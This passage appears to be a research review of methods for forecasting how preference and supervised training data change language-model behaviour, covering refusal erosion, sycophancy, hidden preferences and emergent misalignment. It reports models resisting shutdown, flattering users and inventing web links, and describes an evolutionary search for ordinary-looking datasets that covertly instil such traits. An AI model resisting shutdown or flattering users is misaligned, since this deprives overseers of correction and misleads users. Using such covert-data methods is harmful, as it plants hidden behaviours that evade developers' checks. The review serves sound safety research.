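The first three models were trained on Dolci, and the 70B model was trained on a different preference dataset. All four became less safe, but the increase in harmful responses ranged from 1.2 to 12.3 percentage points. The forecast predicted the direction of the change but not its size on these tests. The models also complied with more harmless requests, and their average accuracy on reasoning tests rose by 3 to 12 points, so developers who looked only at usefulness would have considered the training a success.

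The four changes were all in the same direction, so they cannot show whether the method predicts better than a simple rule that preference training weakens refusals. Goodfire also had reason to expect this result. Earlier in 2026, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri had reported in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* that DPO made OLMo 2 7B more willing to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

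Changing the data and training again gives stronger evidence. Bhalla and colleagues used a refusal vector to find pairs in which the rejected response expressed refusal much more strongly than the chosen one, and removed the 5% of pairs with the largest gap. After DPO on the remaining data, the rate of harmful responses was 15.6% for the Llama 8B model and between 5.0% and 5.8% for the other three. Compliance with harmless requests stayed between 93% and 98%. The removed pairs therefore seem to account for much of the loss of safety.

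Xiao and Aranguri tested the sign more directly by swapping labels. They computed a vector from the difference between the DPO model's harmful answers and the pre-DPO model's refusals, then ranked 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the chosen-minus-rejected difference in activations matched it. Because the vector requires the trained model, this method traces causes after training and is not a forecast. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful responses by 63%, while swapping the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs reduced them by 78%. The larger reduction makes sense if the pairs push the model toward the chosen response, because swapping reverses that push instead of just removing it.

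Their results also show why one group of pairs may not determine the direction of a change. In one cluster, the chosen responses refused harmful requests, yet the model became more compliant on similar prompts, presumably because other pairs outweighed those in this cluster.

### Flattery on physics questions

Sycophancy is a tendency to flatter users or agree with their mistakes. Goodfire expected DPO on Dolci to increase it, but the average over 15 sycophancy tests barely changed. The model already scored high before DPO.

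The prompt-specific version pointed to a narrower change. In one group of physics questions, the chosen responses praised the user while the rejected ones went straight to the answer. For example, when a user complained that nobody had properly explained what a photon is, the chosen response called the concern "profoundly valid", while the rejected response began with a definition.

To test this forecast, Bhalla and colleagues wrote 100 physics prompts containing nonsense equations. A language model rated the praise in each response from 1 to 7. The average rating rose from 1.32 before DPO to 2.18 after.

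A forecast of "no change in sycophancy" would have been about right for the general tests but wrong for these prompts. If physics questions like these made up 0.1% of a broad test on the same scale, the increase of 0.86 would raise the overall average by less than 0.001, so a developer would notice it only by testing them separately.

Bhalla and colleagues checked three other narrow forecasts in the same way. For those three, they also removed the pairs that seemed responsible and reran DPO.

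| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | After DPO without suspected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 28% |
| Crude fan fiction (rating) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Invented web links on sensitive topics (total for 100 prompts) | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise on nonsense physics questions (rating) | 1.32 | 2.18 | Not reported |

All four behaviours rose, as the researchers had predicted. But these were some of the most striking forecasts, not a random sample, so they do not show how often such forecasts are right, and none of them predicted a fall.

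Removing the suspected pairs made little difference, unlike in the refusal experiment. The forecasts got the direction right, but the pairs they were based on may not have been the main cause. For the fan fiction, the researchers found a much larger set of similar examples in OLMo's SFT data. DPO may have strengthened a habit the model had already learned, with help from other, only loosely related pairs. For the physics questions, they instead adjusted the reward to discourage praise. The strongest adjustment lowered the rating to 1.80, still above the level before DPO.

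### When the sign of a pair misleads

The method forecasts changes in features, but someone still has to work out what those changes mean for behaviour. A rise in features for web links suggests that a model will include more links, but doesn't show whether the links will work. Bhalla and colleagues requested each address and found that the increase, which might have looked helpful, was mostly in invented sources.

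Related concepts are also hard to separate. When the researchers tried to stop the model from learning one formatting habit, such as bold text, others such as tables and emojis often became less common too. The forecasting formula assumes that concepts are independent, so it may predict the wrong direction for a particular kind of formatting even when it is right about formatting in general.

DPO can move a model away from the chosen responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes an experiment that trained models solely to refuse unsafe prompts. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both the chosen and the rejected response were refusals. DPO only has to increase the gap between the probabilities of the two responses, and it did so while lowering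 both. Some of the lost probability went to answers that complied.

A chosen-minus-rejected comparison would likely miss this. If both responses contain the same refusal features, those features cancel and the score is close to zero. The forecast would then be no change, although the refusal rate fell by 41 percentage points. The comparison also leaves out the model's usual response, which may differ from both responses in the pair.

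The chosen and rejected responses in a pair may not matter equally either. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines how well DPO works, while the quality of the rejected ones may have relatively little effect. Bhalla and colleagues' score weights both equally, counting a concept present only in the chosen response as +1 and one present only in the rejected response as −1, even if the first influences the model much more.

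### Training without preference pairs

Goodfire announced the method as a way to predict what "RL will amplify or suppress", but the reported tests used DPO. Most reinforcement learning has no chosen and rejected responses to compare before training. Goodfire plans future work on SFT and on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Bhalla and colleagues adapted the method to SFT data when they investigated the fan fiction, but their R² values apply only to DPO.

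If a reward model already exists, Shapira and colleagues' formula suggests another approach. Developers can sample responses from the starting model, score them with the reward model, and compare the average weights of responses with and without a behaviour. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy, this kind of reward gap predicted the direction of the change. Developers have to name the behaviour in advance, whereas SAE features can reveal one that nobody thought to test.

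Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because it is building the method into Silico, a platform for training and debugging models. Silico costs enterprise customers $1,000 per user per month, according to *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with Goodfire's chief technology officer. The company's own researchers produced the R² values and the Dolci case studies. Dolci and the Llama model are public, so outside researchers could repeat the training, count the correct signs and compare the result with a majority-sign baseline.

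## Comparing training data with a known trait

SFT data has no built-in reference response, so forecasters usually compare it with the starting model's own answers to the same prompts. If the training answers flatter the user more than the model's answers do, training will probably make the model more sycophantic.

Researchers measure the difference with a vector for the trait, so they have to choose the trait beforehand.

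### Projecting an answer onto a trait

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced this kind of forecast in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector represents a character trait. Like Ong and colleagues' steering vectors, it is an average difference in activations, but it comes from the model's own responses instead of from the prompts. For *Neural Transparency* (2025), researchers collected 400 responses from a small Llama model, using system prompts that asked for a trait such as empathy or for its opposite. They had another language model check that the trait was present.

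Chen and colleagues' score for a training example is the projection difference:

projection difference = trait vector · (activations on the training answer − activations on the model's own answer)

The sign of the result suggests whether the example will strengthen the trait (positive) or weaken it (negative). Averaging the results over all the examples gives a forecast for the dataset.

Suppose the vector for sycophancy is (0.6, 0.8) and the activations on a training answer are (3, 2). The forecast depends on how the model would have answered.

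| Activations on the model's own answer | Shift | Projection difference | Forecast for sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 | Rises |
| (4, 3) | (−1, −1) | −0.6 − 0.8 = −1.4 | Falls |
| (1, 3.5) | (2, −1.5) | 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 | No change |

The training answer is the same in every row, but it would make a blunt model more sycophantic and a very flattering model less so. The last row has the largest shift, but none of it lies along the trait vector.

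The forecast assumes that the vector will still represent the same trait after training changes the parameters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some indirect support. A sycophancy vector from a checkpoint trained on only 12.6 billion tokens still increased sycophancy when the researchers added it to the finished Apertus-8B base model.

### How well persona vectors rank training examples

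Chen and colleagues compared several datasets on the same persona vector and showed that these vectors can identify data that will give a model a particular trait. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026), a later study that borrows their approach, points out that the method can forecast the effect of a new dataset only if someone has already trained the same model on others.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) independently tested the projection difference on Chen and colleagues' two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and maths solutions with mistakes. Half of the examples in each dataset were harmless. Such data can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer behaves badly on unrelated topics.

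The researchers scored every example, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and retrained the model. Another language model rated how "evil" or sycophantic the retrained model's answers were, from 0 to 100. Removing high-scoring examples generally lowered the rating, and training on only the top 10–20% could produce a model rated more evil than one trained on everything. On insecure code, the rating was about 1 after training on the whole dataset and roughly 10 after training on a selected part.

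Projection worked best when the training data resembled the test questions, as the medical advice and opinion data did. It was less reliable than influence functions on the data with maths mistakes.

These results show that projections can rank examples within a dataset. They are weaker evidence that projections can predict whether a whole dataset will raise or lower a trait, because the bad half of each dataset was included to make the model worse, so an increase in the trait was always the obvious guess.

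Kowal and colleagues also tried projecting only the training answer, without the reference response. This took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 142 for the projection difference and 1,161 for influence functions. In the sycophancy example above, this shortcut would give 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4 in all three rows, so it cannot distinguish a rise from a fall. It also failed completely in some of the tests with maths mistakes.

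Yet the shortcut did best on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues trained a Qwen2 base model on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. This raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the shortcut rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil rating of 0.8. This may be because the model's own answers to these prompts were about equally harmless. Subtracting nearly the same number from every score would not change their order, although it would change which scores were above zero.

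### Adding the data's average to the model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, make a forecast without a trait vector or a reference response. They run the untrained model on the training examples, average the activations at the last token of each, and add the result to the model's activations while it answers test questions:

new activations = old activations + α × average activations on the training data

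If the model then says more often that its favourite animal is the panda, the method predicts that training will increase its preference for pandas. Wang and colleagues call this prediction task Data2Behavior. For one dataset, the method took 449 seconds of computing, compared with 2,519 seconds for training. But the forecaster has to know which questions to ask, because the method would not reveal the preference for pandas without a question about animals.

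Some datasets carried hidden preferences. People and language models had screened the examples to confirm that, as in the subliminal learning experiments, they had no visible connection to the preference. The other datasets contained harmless instructions or code, and for these the researchers measured how often the model gave unsafe answers to attack prompts. The table gives all results as percentages.

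| Model | Training data | Before | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Hidden preference: panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Hidden preference: New York | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Hidden preference: Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Hidden preference: the UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Hidden preference: panda | 1.6 | 23.2 | 63.4 |
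| Qwen2.5-32B | Hidden preference: New York | 15.2 | 38.6 | 17.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Hidden preference: panda | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Hidden preference: New York | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | Instructions, some about safety | 40.75 | 47.25 | 41.85 |
| Qwen3-14B | Instructions, none about safety | 40.75 | 52.10 | 44.85 |
| Qwen3-14B | Secure code | 40.75 | 45.05 | 47.85 |
| Qwen3-14B | Insecure code | 40.75 | 44.85 | 45.40 |

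The forecast had the right direction in 10 of the 12 cases, whereas always predicting a rise would have been right in 11. The forecasts of size were also uneven. The method predicted that 22% of answers would name Reagan, but 98.4% did.

The worst error was on New York, where the forecast was a rise to 83% but the preference almost disappeared. Training on control data with no hidden preference had much the same effect, leaving only 0.8%. The New York examples left the model with a slightly stronger preference for the city than the control data did, so the forecast had the right direction compared with the control data but was badly wrong compared with the starting model.

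The forecast also depends on the choice of α. Wang and colleagues tried values between 0 and 8 and reported the best result, but a forecaster could not know before training which value would give it. For Reagan, with an average over just four examples, the forecast was 15.6% at α = 1 and 17.6% at α = 2. At α = 3 the model's output became nonsense and the figure dropped to zero, which could be mistaken for a predicted fall.

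### Forecasting changes in 265 values

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, published in July 2026, attempts a much broader forecast. It covers 265 values, which it defines as general considerations, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health, that influence how a model answers subjective questions.

Its test has 43,960 questions, each of which sets two values against each other. A language model compares every answer with a set of examples and decides how strongly it favours each value, on a scale from 0 to 6. The value with the higher position wins. A standard formula for tournaments, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the wins and losses into scores:

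chance that value A beats value B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Adding the same number to every score leaves all these chances unchanged, so a value can only rise or fall relative to the others.

The researchers first tracked Olmo-3-7B-Instruct through training, since its developers released the training data and a copy of the model from every stage. The base model often complied with harmful requests. Values related to safety rose during the two stages of SFT, which included data written to teach safety, and fell again during DPO. They had little priority in the final model. This agrees with Goodfire's finding that DPO made Olmo comply with more harmful requests. Reinforcement learning changed the values least, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check.

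The order of stages may differ in other models. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the opinions that Llama and Qwen models expressed on topics such as immigration, and found that SFT generally establishes them. In Olmo, DPO also made a large difference.

To forecast such changes, the researchers built a vector for each value from the example answers in the test. They then represented each training example in three ways:

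- **Activations:** the training answer minus the model's own answer for SFT, and the chosen response minus the rejected one for DPO.
- **Gradients:** the change in activations that would most quickly lower the training loss.
- **Text embeddings:** the same differences as for activations, but using numbers from a separate model that represents the meaning of a text.

They ranked the 265 values by their average projection over the dataset and compared this ranking with the ranking by measured change. The two were positively correlated for most models and methods. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, an earlier paper by Sun, Conmy and Engels on Olmo's DPO stage, reported a rank correlation of 0.741 using the activations alone.

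Activations worked better for DPO and text embeddings for SFT. But embeddings failed on a dataset of buggy code. Training on it weakened some safety values, even though its text was only about programming. Activations gave a moderate correlation on this dataset, presumably because they reflect what the model associates with bad code. Using 1% of a dataset gave nearly the same forecasts as using all of it.

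The method failed on both of Olmo's SFT stages, so it would not have predicted the rise in safety. The researchers call their results "somewhat inconclusive".

Refusal accounts for much of the success because, for many of the values, the answers that favour them most are refusals. When the model refuses more or less often, a large group of values therefore moves together. Someone who knew only that refusals would fall could get most of the ranking right. A forecaster still has to predict whether refusals will rise or fall, and the projections often got this right, but that is closer to one correct prediction of direction per training run than to 265. On a second test, which the researchers wrote with questions that rarely lead to refusals, the changes were less closely related to refusal, though not independent of it.

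### Why a positive projection may not mean a rise

The researchers rank the values because they do not trust the sign of a single projection. Vectors for different values may share a large generic component, and many datasets would align with that component regardless of what a model learns from them.

In this invented example, the average shift in the training data is (1, −0.5). The first number stands for a polished style shared by all the favoured answers, and only the second distinguishes caution from playfulness.

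| Value | Vector | Projection | Projection without the shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | (3, 1) | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Playfulness | (3, −1) | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 | +0.5 |

The projections for playfulness and caution are both positive, so a forecaster who read them directly would predict that caution will rise. The ranking correctly puts playfulness first. Removing the shared part lowers both projections by 3 but doesn't change their order, so it is safer to rely on the ranking than on the sign of each projection.

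But a ranking shows only relative changes. Goodfire's forecasts are also relative, because Goodfire subtracts the average for the rest of the dataset. This matters little for Bradley–Terry scores, which are relative anyway, but it matters to a developer who wants to know whether a model will refuse more or fewer dangerous requests than before.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compares vectors for seven traits, which roughly form two groups. Honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) tended to have similar vectors, as did sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. Vectors from different groups tended to point in opposite directions. This pattern was strongest in Gemma and weakest in Qwen. A dataset that shifts activations towards honesty will therefore often produce forecasts for all seven traits,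 and if one forecast is wrong, several others probably are too.

### When the chosen answer is worse than the model's own

The clearest error in predicted direction in the values study came from HH-Harmless, a set of human preferences about harmful conversations. The chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the forecast was that DPO would make Olmo safer, but it made Olmo less safe.

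The chosen responses were still far less safe than what Olmo would have written. For example, a rejected response might score 1 out of 10 for safety, the chosen response 3, and Olmo's usual answer 8.

| Comparison | Difference | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen − rejected | 3 − 1 = +2 | Safer |
| Chosen − model's own | 3 − 8 = −5 | Less safe |

DPO's loss includes only the two responses in the pair, so training can make the chosen response more probable by taking probability away from the model's usual answer.

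The model's own answer isn't always the right reference either. A base model may respond to a question with more questions, and long SFT can change a model's habits so much that its original answers no longer matter. For DPO data, a cautious forecaster could compare the chosen answers with both the rejected answers and the model's own, and decline to predict a direction when the two comparisons disagree.

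Another experiment shows that the effect of a preference depends on where the model starts. The researchers ran a shorter version of Olmo's DPO stage, then repeated it with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. Swapping reverses the sign of every difference, so the two forecasts are exact mirror images:

forecast after swapping = trait vector · (rejected − chosen) = − original forecast

The actual changes were larger and clearer with the swapped pairs, which raised values associated with refusal, than with the original pairs, whose effects were also harder to predict. SFT had just taught Olmo to be safe, and pushing the model further in that direction was easier than reversing what it had learned.

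The researchers found something similar when they split datasets in half. SFT on only the safer half of WildChat, a collection of real conversations, made Olmo safer than SFT on all of it, despite using half as many examples. Likewise, DPO on only the less safe half of another preference dataset made Olmo even less safe than DPO on the whole dataset did. So examples that push in opposite directions partly cancel out, as an average assumes. But an average projection doesn't measure how strongly a model will resist training, and the effects were weaker and the forecasts worse when the researchers kept only the half that opposed the overall change.

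### Influence functions after 2024

Gradient methods such as influence functions address the same question by estimating how training examples affect the model, and Kowal and colleagues show that the projection difference roughly approximates these methods.

In 2024, Li and colleagues concluded that influence functions perform poorly on language models in most settings. They attributed this partly to errors in approximating curvature and the difficulty of telling when fine-tuning has converged. Besides searching for harmful examples, they tested whether each method could trace an answer to training examples of the same class. On a task with five emotions, plain gradient products were right 26.7% of the time for Llama 2, and comparing activations was right 88.5% of the time. On simple arithmetic, gradient products were right 98% of the time and comparing activations 100%.

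In those tests, a method is correct if it finds the example that people expect to matter. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) instead removed examples and retrained the model to see what changed. They trained Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, then asked it 44 unrelated questions ten times each. About 45% of its answers were misaligned. For each experiment, they averaged the results of 12 training runs with different random seeds.

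| Examples removed (20% of the data) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or chosen at random | About 45% |
| Highest influence | About 40% |
| Lowest influence | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | Little change |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, correctly labelled all of the advice as harmful, but its confidence was a weaker predictor of which examples mattered.

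The influence scores were informative across their whole range. When the researchers trained on separate tenths of the data, the most influential tenth produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the least influential produced about 20 points less.

The choice of target is one likely reason for the better results. Li and colleagues traced one response at a time, which can favour training examples that share the response's wording. Paulo and colleagues combined many responses and gave aligned and misaligned ones opposite signs, so features common to both, such as writing in English, cancelled out. Better estimates of curvature seem to matter less, since comparing the angles of gradients worked almost as well.

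These scores have limits as forecasts. Paulo and colleagues calculated them with a model that had already trained on the bad advice, and the scores worked less well for other models. A low score also doesn't mean that an example makes a model safer. Training on only the least influential 5% of examples still produced about 20% misaligned answers, whereas the starting model rarely gave any.

### Removing examples that resemble unsafe answers

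In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed for gradient scores enough to score a full post-training dataset. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, ignores curvature and uses only the last four blocks of the model's layers. It compresses each example's gradient into a short list of numbers and compares it with the gradients of unsafe responses.

The first test was whether the scores could distinguish 6,000 examples of insecure code from 6,000 similar examples of secure code. The unsafe responses were answers to non-programming questions, written by models trained on the insecure code. The measure is AUC, the chance that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, so guessing gives 0.5.

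| Model used to compute the gradients | Before insecure-code training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

The connection was clear only in the Mistral model that was already misaligned. Before training, the same model scored secure code higher more often than not. A forecaster would have only the figures from before training, and even those were calculated using unsafe answers from the trained models. The results also did not always carry over between models. With Mistral's unsafe answers as the target, the trained Qwen model's AUC fell to 0.247.

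AUC is also an imperfect guide to how training will change a model. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence scores. Yet filtering by influence scores changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard.

SimpleLoRIF was more useful on ordinary data. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular SFT dataset, against about 43,000 unsafe responses. They used a small Qwen model that had not trained on Tulu 3, so developers could do the same before a training run. Scoring took about an hour on eight GPUs. They removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores and trained four other models on the rest. The table shows the success rate of a standard attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request.

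| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a language model judge | 20% removed by SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Attacks became less successful in all four models, as predicted from the scores. The advantage over removing examples at random was smallest for the 8B model, where random removal produced part of the same reduction. Refusals of harmless requests did not rise consistently, and other abilities were mostly preserved, so the models had not simply become less willing to answer.

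Some of the removed examples look like safety training. SimpleLoRIF removed 39% of one subset about attempts to trick models, including a plain refusal to help someone share illegal pornography. Such a refusal may resemble an unsafe response because both concern the same subject. Reddy and colleagues also tried an older method that should correct for this by subtracting each example's similarity to safe responses, but it reduced attacks less in all four models.

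Removing more data eventually reversed the benefit. For Llama 3.2 1B, the attack success rate fell steadily to 30.3% as the share of data removed rose to 20%, but with 40% removed it was 39.0%, slightly higher than with no filtering. The scores ranked the examples usefully but didn't show when removing more would do harm. To find that point, Reddy and colleagues had to retrain the model at each cutoff.

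## Predictions by people and language models that read the data

Persona vectors and gradients require access to a model's internal workings. A simpler way to forecast side effects is to have a person or another language model read the training data and predict how training on it will change a model's behavior. The prediction can state a direction in plain words, such as "it will flatter users more". This method also works for models whose parameters are private.

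Reading the training data is enough to predict a behaviour change when the data openly shows the behaviour. Anyone would expect a model trained on flattering answers to flatter users. Prediction is harder when the side effect has no visible connection to the data. Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with such side effects, too few to measure how well anyone can predict them.

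### A collection of surprising datasets

Ye and colleagues automatically built 6,575 such datasets. They searched for data that makes a model show a chosen behaviour more often, looks like ordinary post-training data and gives readers little idea of its effect. The eight behaviours are encouraging self-harm, encouraging drunk driving, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, talking like someone from the 19th century, becoming distressed when criticised, recommending academic careers, and siding with a more advanced civilization against humanity.

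About a third of the datasets came from an evolutionary search:

1. A language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets.
2. Another model turns each description into about 150 prompts and answers.
3. The researchers fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on each dataset and measure how often it shows the behaviour.
4. Other language models judge how ordinary the data looks and how unexpected its effect would be.
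5. The best descriptions survive, and a language model makes small edits to promising ones to produce the next generation.

The search ranked descriptions by a combined score:

fitness = (how harmless the data looks)^0.8 × (how strongly the trained model shows the behaviour)^0.2

It ran for 40 generations per behaviour and fine-tuned the small model on about 190,000 datasets in all. Most of the other datasets came from a generator that learned to rewrite ordinary answers, or from teacher models that had the trait and answered unrelated questions, as in subliminal learning.

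These methods produced 9,119 candidates. Claude Opus 4.8, which was not used in the search, then judged the trained models' responses again, and the researchers kept the datasets that still raised the behaviour's rate above its starting level.

The effects are often small. For example, one dataset contains answers to questions about how to thicken a beef stew, how to fix a printer and who designed the Hagia Sophia. After the model was trained on it, 5 of its 80 responses encouraged self-harm at least faintly.

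Most of the side effects also appeared in other models. The researchers trained five more Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the datasets raised the behaviour in all five. The share was 85% for the 19th-century persona and 55% for drunk driving. It was 53% for the most surprising datasets and 84% for those that language models had judged correctly.

Some of this agreement may come from effects that almost any fine-tuning has. Ye and colleagues later found that ordinary data also raises some of the behaviours above their starting rates. For a follow-up collection covering 18 behaviours, they therefore required each dataset to raise a behaviour well above its average rate in 40 models trained on random ordinary examples. When they retrained the small model on 540 of those datasets, only 66% met this requirement again.

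### How well people and a language model did

Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine learning researchers to test whether experts could predict the effects, using 64 datasets from the first collection. They excluded four people who misread a dataset that openly showed its behaviour. The other 21 each read eight test datasets and predicted which of the eight behaviours each dataset would increase. They could look at all 150 examples and spent a median of 2.6 minutes per dataset.

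They chose a behaviour that had risen 63% of the time, but random guessing would have scored 50%. With eight options, one might expect 12.5%. That would be right if each dataset raised only its target, the behaviour it was designed to raise, but every dataset in the study raised at least one other behaviour too. The researchers fine-tuned the small model twice more on each dataset and accepted any behaviour that rose both times, as well as the target. For one dataset, the chance of guessing correctly is:

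chance = number of accepted behaviours ÷ 8

The average dataset had about four accepted behaviours, so chance was about 4 ÷ 8 = 50%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86% on the same datasets. The table compares the two ways of scoring and adds a forecaster who always answers "resisting shutdown" without reading anything.

| Forecaster | Any accepted behaviour | Target only |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
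| 21 researchers | 63% | 21% |
| Always "resisting shutdown" | About 67% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

Always predicting an increase would have beaten the researchers, because 43 of the 64 datasets raised resistance to shutdown. Ye and colleagues think fine-tuning makes the small model more willing to engage with questions about being shut down. Without it, the model tends to answer them with disclaimers or standard refusals.

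GPT-5.6 Sol also relied on this answer. It made 192 predictions, three per dataset, and named the target in 110 of them. In 64 of the other 82, it answered "resisting shutdown", and 44 of those answers (69%) counted as correct. Giving the same answer for every dataset would have done almost as well, so these predictions are little evidence that the model understood the data. The 44 correct answers contributed about 23 percentage points to its overall success rate of 86%.

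The target-only score is better evidence of skill, because always giving the same answer scores at most 12.5%. The model has a large lead on this score. The researchers' margin over chance is much less certain, since its 95% confidence interval is about 14 points wide. They also did worse on more natural datasets, scoring 22 points above chance on the least natural third and 7 points above on the most natural third.

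Developers would not normally have a list of eight options. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to suggest up to four side effects without one, a suggestion fully matched the target for 19% of the whole collection, and none matched at all for another 19%.

### A test that would include falls

Every dataset in the collection was chosen because it raised a behaviour. The researchers told the language models this and left out a "none of the above" option because the models had chosen it too often in an early experiment. Forecasters therefore had to predict which behaviour would rise, but never whether a behaviour would rise or fall.

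The small model's scores for seven of the eight behaviours started below 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they could hardly have fallen. Its scores for threats and the 19th-century persona started at exactly zero.

A test of direction would need behaviours that the starting model shows about half the time, such as adding a warning or agreeing with a user's opinion. The forecaster would see a dataset and one behaviour, and answer "rise", "fall" or "no clear change". Each behaviour should rise after training on some datasets and fall after training on others, so that always guessing the more common direction would score poorly.

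Ye and colleagues' methods could probably produce such datasets. They trained their answer-rewriting generator to increase this quantity in the fine-tuned model:

average of [log p(answer showing the behaviour) − log p(neutral answer)]

Swapping the two answers would reward data that makes the behaviour less likely. Random ordinary data could supply many of the cases with no clear change.

### Examples in a prompt as a preview of training

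A forecaster can also put training examples in a language model's prompt and see how it answers a new question, rather than asking it for a prediction. STS uses a similar shortcut when it looks for features that respond to worked examples. The shortcut is reasonable for questions that resemble the examples but much less reliable for unfamiliar ones. For example, fine-tuning a model on insecure code may lead it to give harmful answers on unrelated topics, but putting the code in its prompt generally does not.

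One likely reason is that a model can treat examples in a prompt as relevant only to similar questions. If the examples are about code and the question is about marriage, the model can answer as it normally would, whereas fine-tuning changes parameters that it uses for both subjects. A prompt also usually holds far fewer examples than a training run, which may use thousands of examples several times each.

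A forecaster who relies on this preview will therefore tend to predict no change when training has a side effect on an unrelated subject.

### Training a model to predict its own answers

A project in the Anthropic Fellows Program tried to improve the preview by training models to predict how they would answer after fine-tuning. For each pair of subjects, such as careers and finance, the method works as follows:

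1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on bad career advice.
2. Ask this copy financial questions and record its answers.
3. Give a fresh copy some of the career examples and a financial question in its prompt, and train it to produce the recorded answer.

For example, if the fine-tuned copy recommended putting everything into the stock market, the fresh copy would learn to give that answer after reading the career examples. With enough pairs, it might learn in general how fine-tuning on one subject changes answers about another.

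The project used 100 areas of advice, 50 for training the predictor and 50 for testing it on new ones. The training areas gave 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs. A language model rated how "evil" the predicted and actual answers were, from 0 to 100, and the researchers calculated the typical error:

error = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

The predictor was compared with an untrained model that had the same examples in its prompt. It was also compared with real answers from fine-tuned models, shuffled so that they no longer matched the training data or the test subject.

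The predictor beat all of these baselines with a Qwen model of 4 billion parameters, including on new areas of advice, but it lost to the shuffled answers with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. One set of shuffled answers was almost perfect for the smaller model, so that model's answers hardly depended on the area it had trained on, and there was almost nothing for a predictor to learn.

Bad advice is also an easy case for direction, because anyone who has seen the pattern would expect worse advice in other areas. The project therefore ran a second experiment on habits and preferences, such as how many books a person reads or how they apologise. These changes can go in either direction, because making one answer more likely makes others less likely. The predictor did well with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. But the project measured errors and correlations, not how often the predicted direction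 was right, and some links were easy to guess. For instance, a model trained to say that its dream job was to be an artist became more likely to say that it handled stress with creative activities.

The researchers could not test the predictor on side effects that a person could not have predicted. They tried nine cases from earlier research, along with historical figures, political personas and other material, but fine-tuning models of up to 14 billion parameters did not reproduce any such effect.

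In the closest case, a model learned to call cities now in Poland by their former German names, such as Danzig. The researchers then asked it which country suffers most from aggression and which is too aggressive.

| Model | Suffers most | Too aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the city names | Poland | Germany |
| Not fine-tuned, with examples in the prompt | Ukraine | Russia |
| Predictor trained on other kinds of data | Belgium | Montenegro |

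The fine-tuned model's answers make sense in light of the Second World War, but the predictor missed them.

The researchers suspected that their models were too small to show surprising effects. Ye and colleagues found thousands of such effects in a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, though many are weak. Their collection would be a good next test for a self-predicting model.

### Forecasting the probability of a failure

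Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, set a harder task that includes many cases where training has no effect. Forecasters must give the probability that SFT on a given dataset will make a given model worse in a specific way, such as more deceptive or more sycophantic. The benchmark has over 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 such failures.

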